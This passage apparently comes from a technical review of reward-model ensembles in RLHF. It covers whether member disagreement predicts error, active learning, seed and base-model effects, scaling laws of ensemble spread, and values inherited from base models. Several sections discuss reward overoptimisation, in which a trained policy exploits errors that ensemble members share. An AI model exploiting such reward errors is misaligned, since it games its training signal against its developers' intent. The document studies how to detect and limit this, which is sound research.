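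However, larger models might gain less from separate pretraining. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of language models pretrained with different seeds. After diverging sharply early in training, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smaller ones never did. If reward models inherit that convergence, a pretraining-seed ensemble of large models would be less diverse. The T5 results are ambiguous. Reward models from different pretraining runs agreed slightly more often at the largest size than at the smallest on Helpfulness, but slightly less often on TL;DR.

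## Tests of whether disagreement predicts error

Disagreement within an ensemble is useful as a warning only if it is larger on the answers that the reward models score wrongly. An ensemble can disagree a lot overall without meeting this condition.

The direct test compares disagreement with error, one answer or comparison at a time, and needs some measure of the truth. Two indirect tests are more common. One is calibration, which means that predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Of all the comparisons in which a calibrated model gives the first answer a 70% chance of winning, the first answer wins about 70%. The usual summary sorts $n$ predictions into bins and averages the mismatch:

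$$\text{expected calibration error} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{observed frequency}_m - \text{mean predicted probability}_m\big|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. The other indirect test is active learning, in which the model chooses the examples that people label next. If disagreement marks the comparisons that the reward models understand least, labels for those comparisons should teach them more than labels for random ones. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, which proposes an alternative to ensembles, describes ensemble disagreement (2026) as the most common uncertainty-based rule for making this choice.

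### Choosing which comparisons to label

Gleave and Irving appear to have been the first to run these tests on fine-tuned language reward models. In most runs, each member trained on its own random half of the comparisons, so the members differed in their training data as well as their seeds.

The reward models had 417 million parameters and access to about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, whose human labels were hidden at first. At each step, the method drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the most promising one, up to a total of 4,096 labels. One version chose the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities had the highest variance. The free constant in each member's scores cancels in these probabilities. A second version, Thompson sampling, picked a member at random and followed its preferences. A third ignored the ensemble's disagreement and chose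 the comparison whose predicted probability was closest to 50%.

None of the three did significantly better than choosing at random, whether the budget was 1,024 or 4,096 labels. The result was the same on summaries of news articles, which were not in the training data.

Gleave and Irving have a plausible explanation for the failure of the third version. A reward model may predict 50% because it has not learned what matters in a comparison, or because people really are evenly split. More data can reduce the first kind of uncertainty, called epistemic, but not the second, called aleatoric. Choosing comparisons with predictions near 50% therefore uses many labels where people are almost evenly split. Choosing by disagreement should avoid this, because members that have all learned that people are split will all predict 50%. That makes the failure of the variance rule more surprising.

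This result doesn't prove that disagreement was uninformative. The comparisons might all have been about equally useful for training, or the rule for choosing comparisons by disagreement might have been poor. The method also had to choose from existing pairs of summaries, and new pairs might have been more useful. By Gleave and Irving's count, a similar rule helped in about three quarters of Christiano and colleagues' robotics and Atari tasks.

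### Comparing disagreement with known error

To separate these explanations, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model, the oracle, on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with new labels sampled from the oracle's probabilities. Since they knew the probability behind every label, they could measure the ensemble's error on each comparison as the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's.

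The rank correlation between disagreement and error rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42, the highest value in any of their tests. They report the square of 0.36, 13%, as the share of variance explained (strictly, this is variance in the ranks). If the two quantities follow a joint normal distribution after rescaling, a correlation of 0.36 means that, of two random comparisons, the one with more disagreement also has more error about 62% of the time. At 0.25, this falls to 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

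Larger ensembles partly do better because a variance estimated from a few scores is very noisy. For normally distributed scores, the standard deviation of the estimate, as a fraction of the true variance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{k-1}}$$

which is 100% for three members, 71% for five and 22% for 42. If this noise accounts for the whole rise in correlation, a rough calculation with the logarithm of the variance puts the usual five members at about 0.30 and an infinite ensemble at only 0.37. Gleave and Irving are more optimistic and suggest, by extrapolating their curve, that thousands of members might be enough. The calculation suggests that most of the achievable gain had already come by 42, although it ignores the fact that the ensemble's own error also changes as members are added.

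Giving each member a random half of the data raised the average correlation slightly, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped at all three model sizes. The correlation is therefore probably weak for fine-tuning-seed ensembles too. Larger reward models did modestly better.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the correlation was weak because the ensemble members shared a base model. They reason that fine-tuning needs few labels because each member stays close to the base model, but that this also keeps the members alike. The later T5 experiments with separate pretraining runs support the claim about similarity. The oracle test can't confirm that similarity caused the weak correlation, because every ensemble in it started from a single base model. The test also covered only summarisation, where random selection may be unusually hard to beat, and it could not detect mistakes that the oracle shared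 with the ensemble, such as a preference for length learned from the human labels.

### Why good calibration is not enough

In the same experiments, the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size and data. This is consistent with the weak correlation, because calibration is measured over groups of predictions, and errors in opposite directions can cancel within a group.

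Suppose people prefer the first summary with 90% probability in half of the comparisons and 50% in the other half, and every member predicts 70% for every comparison. People prefer the first summary 70% of the time overall, so the predictions are perfectly calibrated. But each prediction is off by 20 percentage points, even though the members never disagree. An ensemble of five exact copies of one well-calibrated reward model would also pass this calibration test.

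### Ten heads with high variance

The ten reward models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* disagree so much that the paper can seem to support the opposite view. A full Gemma-2B-IT model with one output head was first trained on preference pairs until its loss reached 0.3. The base model was then frozen, nine new heads were added, and all ten heads were trained for half a pass through the data. On the preferred answers in four RewardBench categories, the variance of the ten scores ranged from 3 to 14, with a median above 3 in every category. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of two points, and a two-point gap between two answers implies an 88% preference for the higher-scoring one.

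Much of this variance could be harmless, because each head can add its own arbitrary constant to its scores, which can raise the variance without changing any ranking. Such constants would produce the reported range, which starts at 3 instead of near zero. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* checks for this by taking the difference between each head's scores for the preferred and rejected answers, which removes any constant. It describes the variance of these differences as substantial but gives no number in the text.

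That rules out constants as the whole explanation, but not differences of scale. Suppose three heads score the preferred answer 2, 4 and 6 points above the rejected one only because the second head's scores are twice as spread out as the first's, and the third's are three times as spread out. The differences have a sample variance of 4, yet all three heads choose the same answer in every comparison. To tell differences of scale from other disagreement, one would need to know how often the heads prefer different answers, or how much they disagree once their scores are put on a common scale.

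The random starting weights may also account for much of the variance. The heads trained for 2,060 steps with AdamW, at a learning rate that started at 0.00001 and then fell. AdamW usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate per step, so training could have moved each weight by only about 0.01 in total. A common default for a layer with 2,048 inputs draws the starting weights from between −0.022 and 0.022. If the experiment used something similar, a typical weight started about as far from zero as training could move it. The trained heads would then keep much of their random starting values, even in directions where the convexity argument implies that longer training would make them agree.

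The paper does not compare the variance with error, but one experiment tests whether the variance is useful. The experiment trained 80 GPT-2 policies with an ordinary KL penalty and 80 with a KL penalty multiplied by the variance of each answer's scores, to limit how far the policy moved towards uncertain answers. A separate 8-billion-parameter reward model provided the true reward. The average true reward was about the same for both groups (0.31 and 0.34), but multiplying the penalty by the variance reduced the variance in true reward between policies from 0.076 to 0.012, and the share of policies that ended up worse than the starting policy from 29% to 5%.

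This is encouraging, and the comparison was fairly balanced. The variance-weighted penalty had a coefficient of 0.05 and the ordinary one had 0.2, so the two have similar strength when the variance is about 4. A useful control would be to shuffle the variances between answers. If the policies were just as stable, the heads' disagreement about particular answers could not explain the stability. The accompanying theorem doesn't help here because it assumes that errors average zero and are independent between answers, which excludes shared error. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* warns that poorly calibrated variances could make the penalty too strong or too weak.

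### Pulling heads towards their random starts

Random starting weights can be useful if their influence persists after training only where the data provide little information. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a term to the loss that pulls each head towards its own starting values, which keeps the heads from converging.

The effect is easy to calculate for a linear head. Take one direction in which the loss has curvature $\kappa$ and its minimum at $w^*$, and let $a$ be the strength of the pull towards the starting value $w_0$. Training minimises

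$$\frac{\kappa}{2}(w-w^*)^2 + \frac{a}{2}(w-w_0)^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \frac{\kappa w^* + a w_0}{\kappa + a}$$

If the starting values have variance $\tau_0^2$, the variance that remains between the trained heads is

$$\tau_0^2\left(\frac{a}{\kappa+a}\right)^2$$

In directions along which the training pairs never differ, $\kappa$ is zero and the heads keep all their initial variance. In directions where the data are informative enough to make $\kappa$ nine times $a$, only 1% of that variance remains. Disagreement then reflects how well the data cover a direction rather than how early training stopped.

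It still underestimates the uncertainty. A Bayesian calculation that treats the starting distribution as a prior, with a matching value of $a$, would leave $a/(\kappa+a)$ of the variance, or 10% in the same example. The heads agree more than they should because they all train on the same labels, so chance variation in the labels shifts all their predictions in the same way.

The pull doesn't always help. *RewardUQ* tried three strengths of it, including zero, for its ensembles of heads, and chose zero for two of the ten base models. It also uses Eisenstein and colleagues' loss term to centre rewards on zero.

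### How ensembles compare with other uncertainty estimates

*RewardUQ* mainly compares four ways of estimating the uncertainty of each reward. One uses LoRA, which freezes the base model and trains small low-rank additions to its weights. Another builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A reward can then be calculated from the policy's probabilities.

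| Method | Where the uncertainty comes from | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 small networks with different random starts | Frozen |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 sets of additions, each with its own linear head | Adapted by the additions |
| Dropout | 20 random masks on the final features of a DPO-trained model | Fine-tuned |
| Bayesian linear head | A formula for the uncertainty of one head's weights | Frozen |

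None of these is an ensemble of fully fine-tuned copies. The LoRA ensemble comes closest, since its members can differ below the output head.

Each method gives a reward $r$ and an uncertainty $u$, which define an interval from $r - bu$ to $r + bu$ for a chosen multiplier $b$. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two answers do not overlap. Let $T$ and $F$ be the shares of comparisons that the reward model gets right and wrong, and $T_c$ and $F_c$ the shares that are also confident. The main score is

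$$\frac{T_c}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{F_c}{F + 0.2T}$$

so it rises when the model is confident and right, and falls when it is confident and wrong.

The Bayesian linear head scored best in most settings, but the head ensemble beat it when both were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. On ordinary Qwen3 models, the two methods with frozen base models did worse than LoRA and dropout, but they improved a great deal when they started from the versions already trained as reward models. Larger base models brought diminishing gains, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

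The strong result for the Bayesian head is awkward for the ensembles. Its uncertainty for an answer with features $h$ is

$$u = \sqrt{h^\top H^{-1} h}, \qquad H = \sum_j d_j d_j^\top + aI$$

where $d_j$ is again the difference between the two answers' features in training pair $j$, and $a$ is now the strength of a pull towards zero. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers changes the sign of $d_j$ but leaves $H$ the same. The formula therefore measures only how well the training pairs cover the answer's features and ignores which answers people preferred. In most settings, this scored higher than disagreement between 20 trained heads, though the score also depends on how accurate the rewards are.

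That dependence makes the score a weak test of disagreement. If every answer has the same uncertainty, the confident predictions are those with a large gap between the two rewards, and these are more often right. For example, suppose the model is calibrated, half the comparisons have a gap of 2 points and half a gap of 0.5, and only the large gaps count as confident. The score is then 0.40, even though the uncertainty does not distinguish one answer from another. A method with constant uncertainty would have been a useful baseline, but the comparison does not include one.

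The methods were also similarly well calibrated, with expected calibration errors generally below 0.1. A second measure uses upper and lower bounds on each preference probability and counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside them. It was usually below 0.04 but rose sharply for the head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. *RewardUQ* suggests that overfitting caused the rise. Low values on this measure are easy to get, because bounds wide enough to include every probability always score zero.

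### Later active-learning results

Two larger studies have since used ensembles of heads for active learning, with different conclusions. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen base model, the pull towards random starts (weakened over time) and the centring term. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote answers, the ensemble helped choose two of the answers, and a 235-billion-parameter language model judged which was better. The table gives the improvement over the base model from training a new reward model, or a policy with DPO, on the resulting data.

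| How the pair was chosen | Reward model | DPO policy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| Widest range of preference probabilities | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Largest gap the uncertainty allows | +0.339 | +0.120 |
| Best and worst answers according to the judge | +0.318 | +0.111 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 for reward models and 0.008 for policies as insignificant. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair was no better than choosing at random for training reward models, and worse for training policies. The rule itself may be part of the problem, because it favours pairs that look equally good, on which a label is least reliable. If the two intervals allow the reward gap to vary by one point either way, the preference probability can range over 46 percentage points when the expected gap is zero, but only 10 when it is three.

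Choosing pairs of answers that might differ greatly in quality worked much better. Pairing the answers the judge rated best and worst worked nearly as well without an ensemble, but the judge had to rate all 30 answers. So most of the benefit seems to come from pairing a good answer with a bad one. The ensemble helped by finding such pairs with fewer judgements, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that help came from its members' disagreement and how much from their mean score.

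Google DeepMind researchers had more success using disagreement to choose which pairs of answers to label. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) attached 100 small heads to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma reward model. Each head's score was the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random network, and the fixed network served the same purpose as the pull towards random starts. The policy generated 16 answers to each prompt, and the researchers requested a label for the pair on which the heads' preference probabilities varied most. They then updated both the reward model and the policy on each new batch. With fewer than 20,000 simulated labels, the policy matched one trained in the ordinary way on 200,000.

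Not all of this tenfold saving comes from disagreement. A version that learned continuously but chose pairs at random also did much better than ordinary training, and Asghari and colleagues attribute large gains to both continuous learning and the choice of pairs. The result still counts against a simple reading of Gleave and Irving's explanation, because the 100 heads shared every layer below them and their disagreement nevertheless helped choose which pairs to label. More members, permanent random networks and freshly written answers may all have contributed, but no experiment has tested them separately.

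Disagreement can also be useful for active learning without predicting error well enough to protect against overoptimisation. In active learning, it only needs to find useful comparisons more often than chance, and the new labels can correct errors even after the policy has found them. A conservative aggregation rule gets no new labels. Errors that the ensemble members share remain a problem for both methods, since active learning based on disagreement is unlikely to request labels for them.

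### Answers written to score well

Most of these tests use answers that were not optimised against the ensemble. Gleave and Irving used existing summaries, and *RewardUQ* left out reinforcement learning so that its effects would not obscure the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Asghari and colleagues did use answers from a policy in training, but they measured the policy's success, not whether the heads disagreed more where the heads were wrong.

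A correlation measured on ordinary answers could easily overstate how well disagreement predicts error during policy training. It includes answers that the ensemble underrates as well as those it overrates, while training moves the policy towards the overrated ones. A penalty for disagreement can also steer the policy towards errors that the ensemble's members share. A few such errors would barely change a correlation computed over thousands of ordinary answers, but the policy could exploit just one of them across many prompts.

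*Nothing to Disagree About* (2026), a study outside reward modelling, shows how quickly the relation between disagreement and error can weaken away from familiar data. It tests ensembles built on frozen features in world models, which predict how a physical scene will change. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.56 one step ahead but fell to about 0.2 by 11 to 15 steps ahead, even though disagreement kept growing. Pooling all the steps hid this decline because disagreement and error both grow with time. The step number alone ranked the pooled errors as well as disagreement did.

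Training time or answer length could confound a test of reward models in the same way, so the test would have to compare answers of similar length from the same stage of training. The data would not be hard to get, because Coste and colleagues' simulation produces five scores and a gold score for every answer the policy writes, enough to calculate the correlation between disagreement and error at each stage of optimisation.

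## Measurements of how much a shared base model fixes in advance

When only the fine-tuning seed varies, every member of an ensemble starts from the same pretrained weights, and fine-tuning is very short compared with pretraining. The base model may therefore determine much of a reward model's behaviour before the seed has any effect. Most measurements of this come from text classifiers and ordinary language models, so they apply to reward models only to the extent that the training is similar.

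### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early pretrained language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the new output head and the order of the training examples, as members of a fine-tuning-seed ensemble do.

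On sentences like those in the training data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. They also made mostly the same mistakes. A typical copy got about 16% of the examples wrong. Because any two copies were about equally accurate and disagreed on only 6.9% of examples on average, the second was right and the first wrong on at most about 3.5% of examples. The second copy therefore also failed on at least 78% of the first copy's mistakes. All 100 copies failed on the same 526 of the 9,815 examples, about a third of a typical copy's mistakes. Some of those examples arguably have wrong labels, while others require counting or world knowledge.

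The copies differed much more on HANS, a test set on which simple shortcuts give wrong answers. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, and accuracy on examples like this ranged from 0% to 66%. But on passive sentences such as "The student was stopped by the doctor", no copy got more than 4% right when asked whether the student stopped the doctor. The same shortcut explains both failures. An ensemble of these copies would often have disagreed about the swapped sentences but been almost unanimously wrong about the passive ones.

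According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the 100 copies fall into two groups, one that uses syntax and one that mostly ignores word order. The groups lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Fine-tuning seeds can therefore lead copies of one base model to different solutions, not just slight variations on one.

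McCoy and colleagues conjectured that repeating pretraining would make the copies vary even more. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, made this testable by pretraining 25 BERT models with different seeds. Each model took about 1,728 hours on Google's TPU chips. According to the summary in *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023), they found that agreement on individual examples varied with the seed, and that the gap was larger on unfamiliar data.

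### Head weights and data order

McCoy and colleagues varied the head's initial weights and the data order together. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, separated the two by giving each its own seed and running every combination. They fine-tuned BERT-large (340 million parameters) on four classification tasks. The new head had 2,048 weights, or 0.0006% of the total. They used 25 seeds of each kind on the three smaller tasks and 15 of each on the largest, for a total of 2,100 runs.

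The table gives the standard deviation of the validation score, in points out of 100. The last two columns show the average standard deviation within groups of runs that shared one of the two seeds.

| Task | Training examples | All runs | Same head weights | Same data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 3,700 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 2,500 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 8,600 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
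| Sentiment (SST) | 67,000 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Dodge and colleagues conclude that the head and the data order contribute about equally to the variation. In the table, fixing either one hardly reduces it. On the paraphrase task, fixing the head removes about 10% of the variance and fixing the order about 6%. If the two effects simply added up, those shares would sum to 100%, so most of the variation must depend on the particular combination of head and order.

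When training is stable, seeds matter less than these numbers suggest. On the three small tasks, some runs failed, doing little better than always guessing the most common label. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on the paraphrase task. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.24 points for BERT-large and 0.80 for the smaller BERT-base. With the noise from a limited test set removed, the estimated standard deviations were 2.08 points for BERT-large and 0.21 for BERT-base. Nearly all the variation among BERT-large runs therefore reflected differences in overall quality, while BERT-base runs differed little in quality. Preference datasets are closer in size to the sentiment dataset, where scores barely changed between seeds, than to the small ones. The T5 reward models' accuracy was similarly stable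 across seeds.

Dodge and colleagues also found initial head weights that did well on several tasks. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compared only five seeds, on a larger set of tasks, and found none that was consistently better. A developer probably cannot find one good seed and reuse it across tasks.

Studies of training from scratch show the same overlap between sources of randomness. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five language models with 300 million parameters under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of their loss was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Varying either one alone gave most of the benefit of ensembling, and varying the data order gave slightly more than varying the weights. *Measuring Task-Agnostic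 Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also found signs that data order somewhat more strongly affects how different kinds of text contribute to learning. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), starting weights and data order had about equal effects on accuracy on unfamiliar data, and changing either could move it by more than 90 points in the most extreme cases.

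Yang and Park paired the starting weights of ten pretraining seeds with one another's data orders. How well a seed originally generalised did not predict how well its starting weights did with other data orders (correlation −0.12) or how well its data order did with other starting weights (0.02). They ran each combination only once, but the result is consistent with the pattern in Dodge and colleagues' table.

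Changing both sources of randomness in an ensemble probably produces little more disagreement than changing one, if all the weights train for long enough. The head's starting weights matter more when the base is frozen.

### What models lose by sharing early training

A pretrained base is an extreme case of shared training. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured what happens when language models share a smaller part of it. They use a measure of disagreement called spread, which is the average loss of the members minus the loss of the ensemble:

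$$\text{spread} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} L(q_i) - L(q_{\text{ens}})$$

$q_i$ is member $i$'s probability distribution over the next token, and $L$ is the average negative log-probability of the token that actually follows. The ensemble averages the members' log-probabilities and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and one member gives them probabilities of 80% and 20% while another gives them 20% and 80%. The ensemble gives each token 50%. The members' average loss is 0.916 and the ensemble's is 0.693, whichever token follows, so the spread is 0.223. If both members had given 80% and 20%, the spread would have been zero, even if both were wrong. Spread for language models is thus the counterpart of the variance in the identity for squared error.

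To vary the amount of shared training, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small transformers that read text one byte at a time and saved each model at four points during training. From each point, they continued training all the weights with the remaining data in a different order. They compared the spread between the original model and its branch with the spread between two models trained independently, with different starting weights and data orders. The table gives the first spread as a share of the second, measured on held-out text at the end of training.

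| Parameters | 0.5% of training shared | 2.5% shared | 12.5% shared | 62.5% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 million | 89.9% | 83.7% | 65.9% | 24.7% |
| 6.3 million | 94.9% | 88.5% | 70.0% | 28.4% |
| 21 million | 94.4% | 86.6% | 68.7% | 30.7% |
| 50 million | 92.6% | 84.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |
| 170 million | 90.5% | 83.0% | 68.8% | 38.3% |
| Fitted law | 91.9% | 83.4% | 66.0% | 30.5% |

The law in the last row, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted to the same models' results on newer web text, is

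$$\text{share of spread lost} \approx 0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

where $b$ is the amount of training before the branch and $T$ is the total. Sharing half of the training gives $0.857 \times 0.735 = 0.63$, a loss of 63%. Sharing nine tenths gives $0.857 \times 0.954 = 0.82$, a loss of 82%. The exponent is close to one half, so the loss grows roughly with the square root of the shared fraction. The earliest training therefore does the most, for its length, to make models alike. The first eighth removes about a third of the spread.

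Data order is a strong source of disagreement by itself, but it adds little once the starting weights differ. The branches in the first column shared their starting weights and the first 0.5% of training, yet different data orders afterwards gave them 90 to 95% of the independent spread. Among models that already had different starting weights, also varying the data order raised the spread by only about 4%.

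Models with highly correlated weights can still make different predictions. When branches shared 62.5% of training with the original model, their final weights had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 with the original's, but the spread in predictions within these pairs was still at least a quarter of the spread between independently trained models.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also froze the models at the latest branching point and trained pairs of LoRA adapters on them. The spread was two to four times smaller than for branches that trained all their weights, and only 9 to 18% of the independent spread. Larger adapters did not consistently increase it. The LoRA runs also used a different optimiser, learning rate and warm-up, so the low rank may not be the only cause. Still, the result suggests that members of reward-model ensembles that combine LoRA with a shared base may differ too little.

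### Applying the law to reward models

Members of a fine-tuning-seed ensemble share all of their pretraining. In their simulation, Coste and colleagues trained each reward model for five epochs on 46,000 prompts with two answers each. Even at 500 tokens per prompt-answer pair, that is 230 million tokens, compared with the 300 billion used to pretrain Pythia. The members therefore share more than 99.9% of their training tokens, and the law gives a loss of about 86%.

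The law is unreliable there. Models that share all their training are identical, but the formula predicts that they keep 14% of the spread, a failure that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note. The latest-branching models they tested shared 62.5% of training, so even the figure for nine tenths is an extrapolation. Each model size also had only one original model and one independent model for comparison, so the experiment cannot show how much the law would vary between training runs.

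Reward-model training also differs from that of the branches, which continued to predict the next token on the same stream of text, with the same output layer and the optimiser's saved state. A reward model gets a new random head, new data and a new objective, which could restore some of the disagreement that the shared pretraining removed.

The T5 reward models suggest that this happens. Fine-tuning seeds accounted for 27 to 59% of the overrating that varied with the seeds. This share and the share of spread that the branches kept estimate roughly the same ratio of variances, which would be at most 14% under the law. The comparison is loose, because the T5 figures describe the answers that a reward model scored highest, while the law averages over all tokens. Still, reward models with a shared base are probably less alike than the law implies.

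Fine-tuning seeds accounted for more of the variation in larger T5 models. In the byte models that shared 62.5% of training, the remaining spread rose with model size, from 24.7% to 38.3% of the spread between independently trained models. Larger models may therefore lose less disagreement by sharing a base. However, the byte models are tiny, and their trend appears only at the latest branching point.

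### Spread in larger models

Spread falls slowly as language models grow. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured it in separately trained models from several public families and in their own byte models, and found that it shrinks as $N^{-\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\gamma$ is between about 0.08 and 0.20. Models ten times larger therefore have about 17 to 37% less spread.

Some of the models' loss is unavoidable, because no model could predict text perfectly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues subtract an estimate of this loss and split the rest into two parts. They call the spread visible. They call the ensemble's own avoidable loss invisible, because the members' disagreement does not show it. The invisible part falls by about 32 to 53% for every tenfold increase in size, faster than the spread. The visible share of the avoidable loss therefore grows, and they argue that ensembles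 become more useful at larger scales.

The share is still small. In the Delphi family, whose members differ in their pretraining seeds, it rises from 9.3% at 447 million parameters to 14.4% at 9.7 billion with the highest estimate of the unavoidable loss. With the lowest estimate, it hardly grows, from 7.6% to 8.7%. In either case, separately pretrained models have most of the avoidable loss in common, and models built on the same base would have more of it in common.

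Spread can still indicate where a language model is wrong. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how far each prediction was from that of a stronger reference model. At the largest size in each of four public families, spread explained 27 to 54% of the variance in this distance, compared with 10 to 27% for the uncertainty of a single model's own predictions. This is more encouraging than Gleave and Irving's weak correlation, but the conditions were easier. The models were pretrained separately or came from different generations, and nothing was searching for text they would misjudge. For the Qwen and Delphi families, the reference model also came from the same family and could share their errors. In the byte models, a single model's own uncertainty worked better than spread at every size.

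Most ensembles still predicted text less well than a single larger model with the same total parameters or training compute. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' laws predict that pairs will eventually do better. For one model family, at equal training compute, the predicted crossover is between 20 billion and 750 billion parameters per member. This crossover does not transfer to fine-tuning-seed ensembles, because they have less spread to gain from but also need only one pretraining run.

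### Training members to disagree

If a shared history makes models too alike, a developer could reward them for disagreeing. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this with models that had shared 62.5% of their training. The original model trained as usual, while the branch minimised

$$L(q_{\text{branch}}) - 2\lambda \cdot \text{spread}$$

so that larger values of $\lambda$ favoured more disagreement with the original. At $\lambda = 1$, this amounts to training the branch to make the pair's combined predictions as good as possible. The table shows the result for models of about 2.8 million parameters, with losses in bits per byte.

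| Pair | Average loss of the members | Spread | Loss of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary branch | 1.5421 | 0.0075 | 1.5346 |
| Branch trained to disagree | 1.5544 | 0.0204 | 1.5340 |
| Independent seeds | 1.5421 | 0.0303 | 1.5118 |

Across four model sizes, the extra training term raised the spread to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its ordinary value, but it also raised the members' losses, which cancelled 93 to 106% of the increase. The ensemble therefore improved little or not at all. Most of the added disagreement came from errors that the term had introduced. Independent seeds gave more spread without making the members worse.

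### Values inherited from the base model

None of these experiments identifies what the members of a reward-model ensemble would have in common, but Christian and colleagues provide an example. Besides their own reward models, they studied ten leading ones built on Llama or Gemma. They used psychologists' dictionaries of words about agency (such as "success" and "capability") and communion (such as "love" and "friends"). Each reward model scored these words as possible answers to 54 differently worded prompts asking for the best or worst thing ever.

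When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma ones did, and communion words lower. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43, so the averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. If ranks were normally distributed, a random draw from the group with the higher average would beat a random draw from the other about 61% of the time. The groups also differed in their top answers, which matter most for a policy. Among the ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma models had on average five communion words and no agency words, and the Llama models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently reward models ranked words.

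These reward models had different developers and training data, so the base might not have been responsible. Two further tests support that explanation. Llama and Gemma already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, both as instruction-tuned models and straight after pretraining. The probabilities also imply a reward. Under the KL-penalised objective, the reward that would turn a language model $\pi_1$ into another, $\pi_2$, is

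$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + C(x)$$

Very unlikely words can dominate this ratio, so Christian and colleagues weighted its logarithm by the average probability that the two models assigned to each word. They compared every Gemma 2 model with Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. In all 21 pairs, turning Gemma into Llama would require a higher reward for "Freedom" than for "Love". The gap generally grew with the size of either model.

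In the second test, the researchers trained Llama and Gemma reward models on identical data. On the dataset of 77,000 pairs, the gap stopped narrowing after roughly a third of the training. On the other dataset, training on 13,000, 27,000 or 53,000 pairs did not reduce the gap substantially, but training on 106,000 did. Reward models built on Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than those built on Gemma, and their gap from the Llama models did not narrow during training on the 77,000 pairs. Among reward models from other researchers, a clear gap between Llama and Gemma remained after more than 630,000 pairs. These models were trained with a term that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its preferences.

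Coste and colleagues trained their reward models on less than half as many preference pairs as Christian and colleagues needed to reduce the gap between base models, and so did Eisenstein and colleagues for the Helpfulness task. However, Christian and colleagues trained with LoRA, which may keep a reward model closer to its base than full fine-tuning would. They also tested only one-word answers. Because they fixed the random seeds, their results do not show how large the gap between bases is compared with the differences between seeds.

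Five Gemma reward models would probably all favour communion, so a conservative aggregation rule for the ensemble would have little disagreement to penalise. Adding Llama models would show that the preference depends on the base model, but not which ranking people would endorse. The risk is probably greatest when the policy also comes from Gemma, because its probabilities already favour communion before training starts.

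## Trials of other ways to make members differ

Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that adding members to a fine-tuning-seed ensemble can only bring its mean closer to the average over all seeds. To change that average, a developer has to vary something besides the seed. Some researchers have let the members share more than they do in the seed recipe, to save memory and computing time, while others have let them share less.

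### Several heads on one trained base

In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) gave one language model three output heads with different random starts. They trained the heads and the whole shared base together and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. The reward model and the policy were OPT models (an open family from Meta) with 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold reward model was an OPT model with 6.7 billion. They ran PPO for 15 epochs on AlpacaFarm's instructions, with three seeds per method.

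With a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell, as usual. The three-headed model reduced the decline, and its gold scores were similar to those of an ensemble of three separately trained models. Its training took one pass through the data, while the ensemble's took nine, three for each member.

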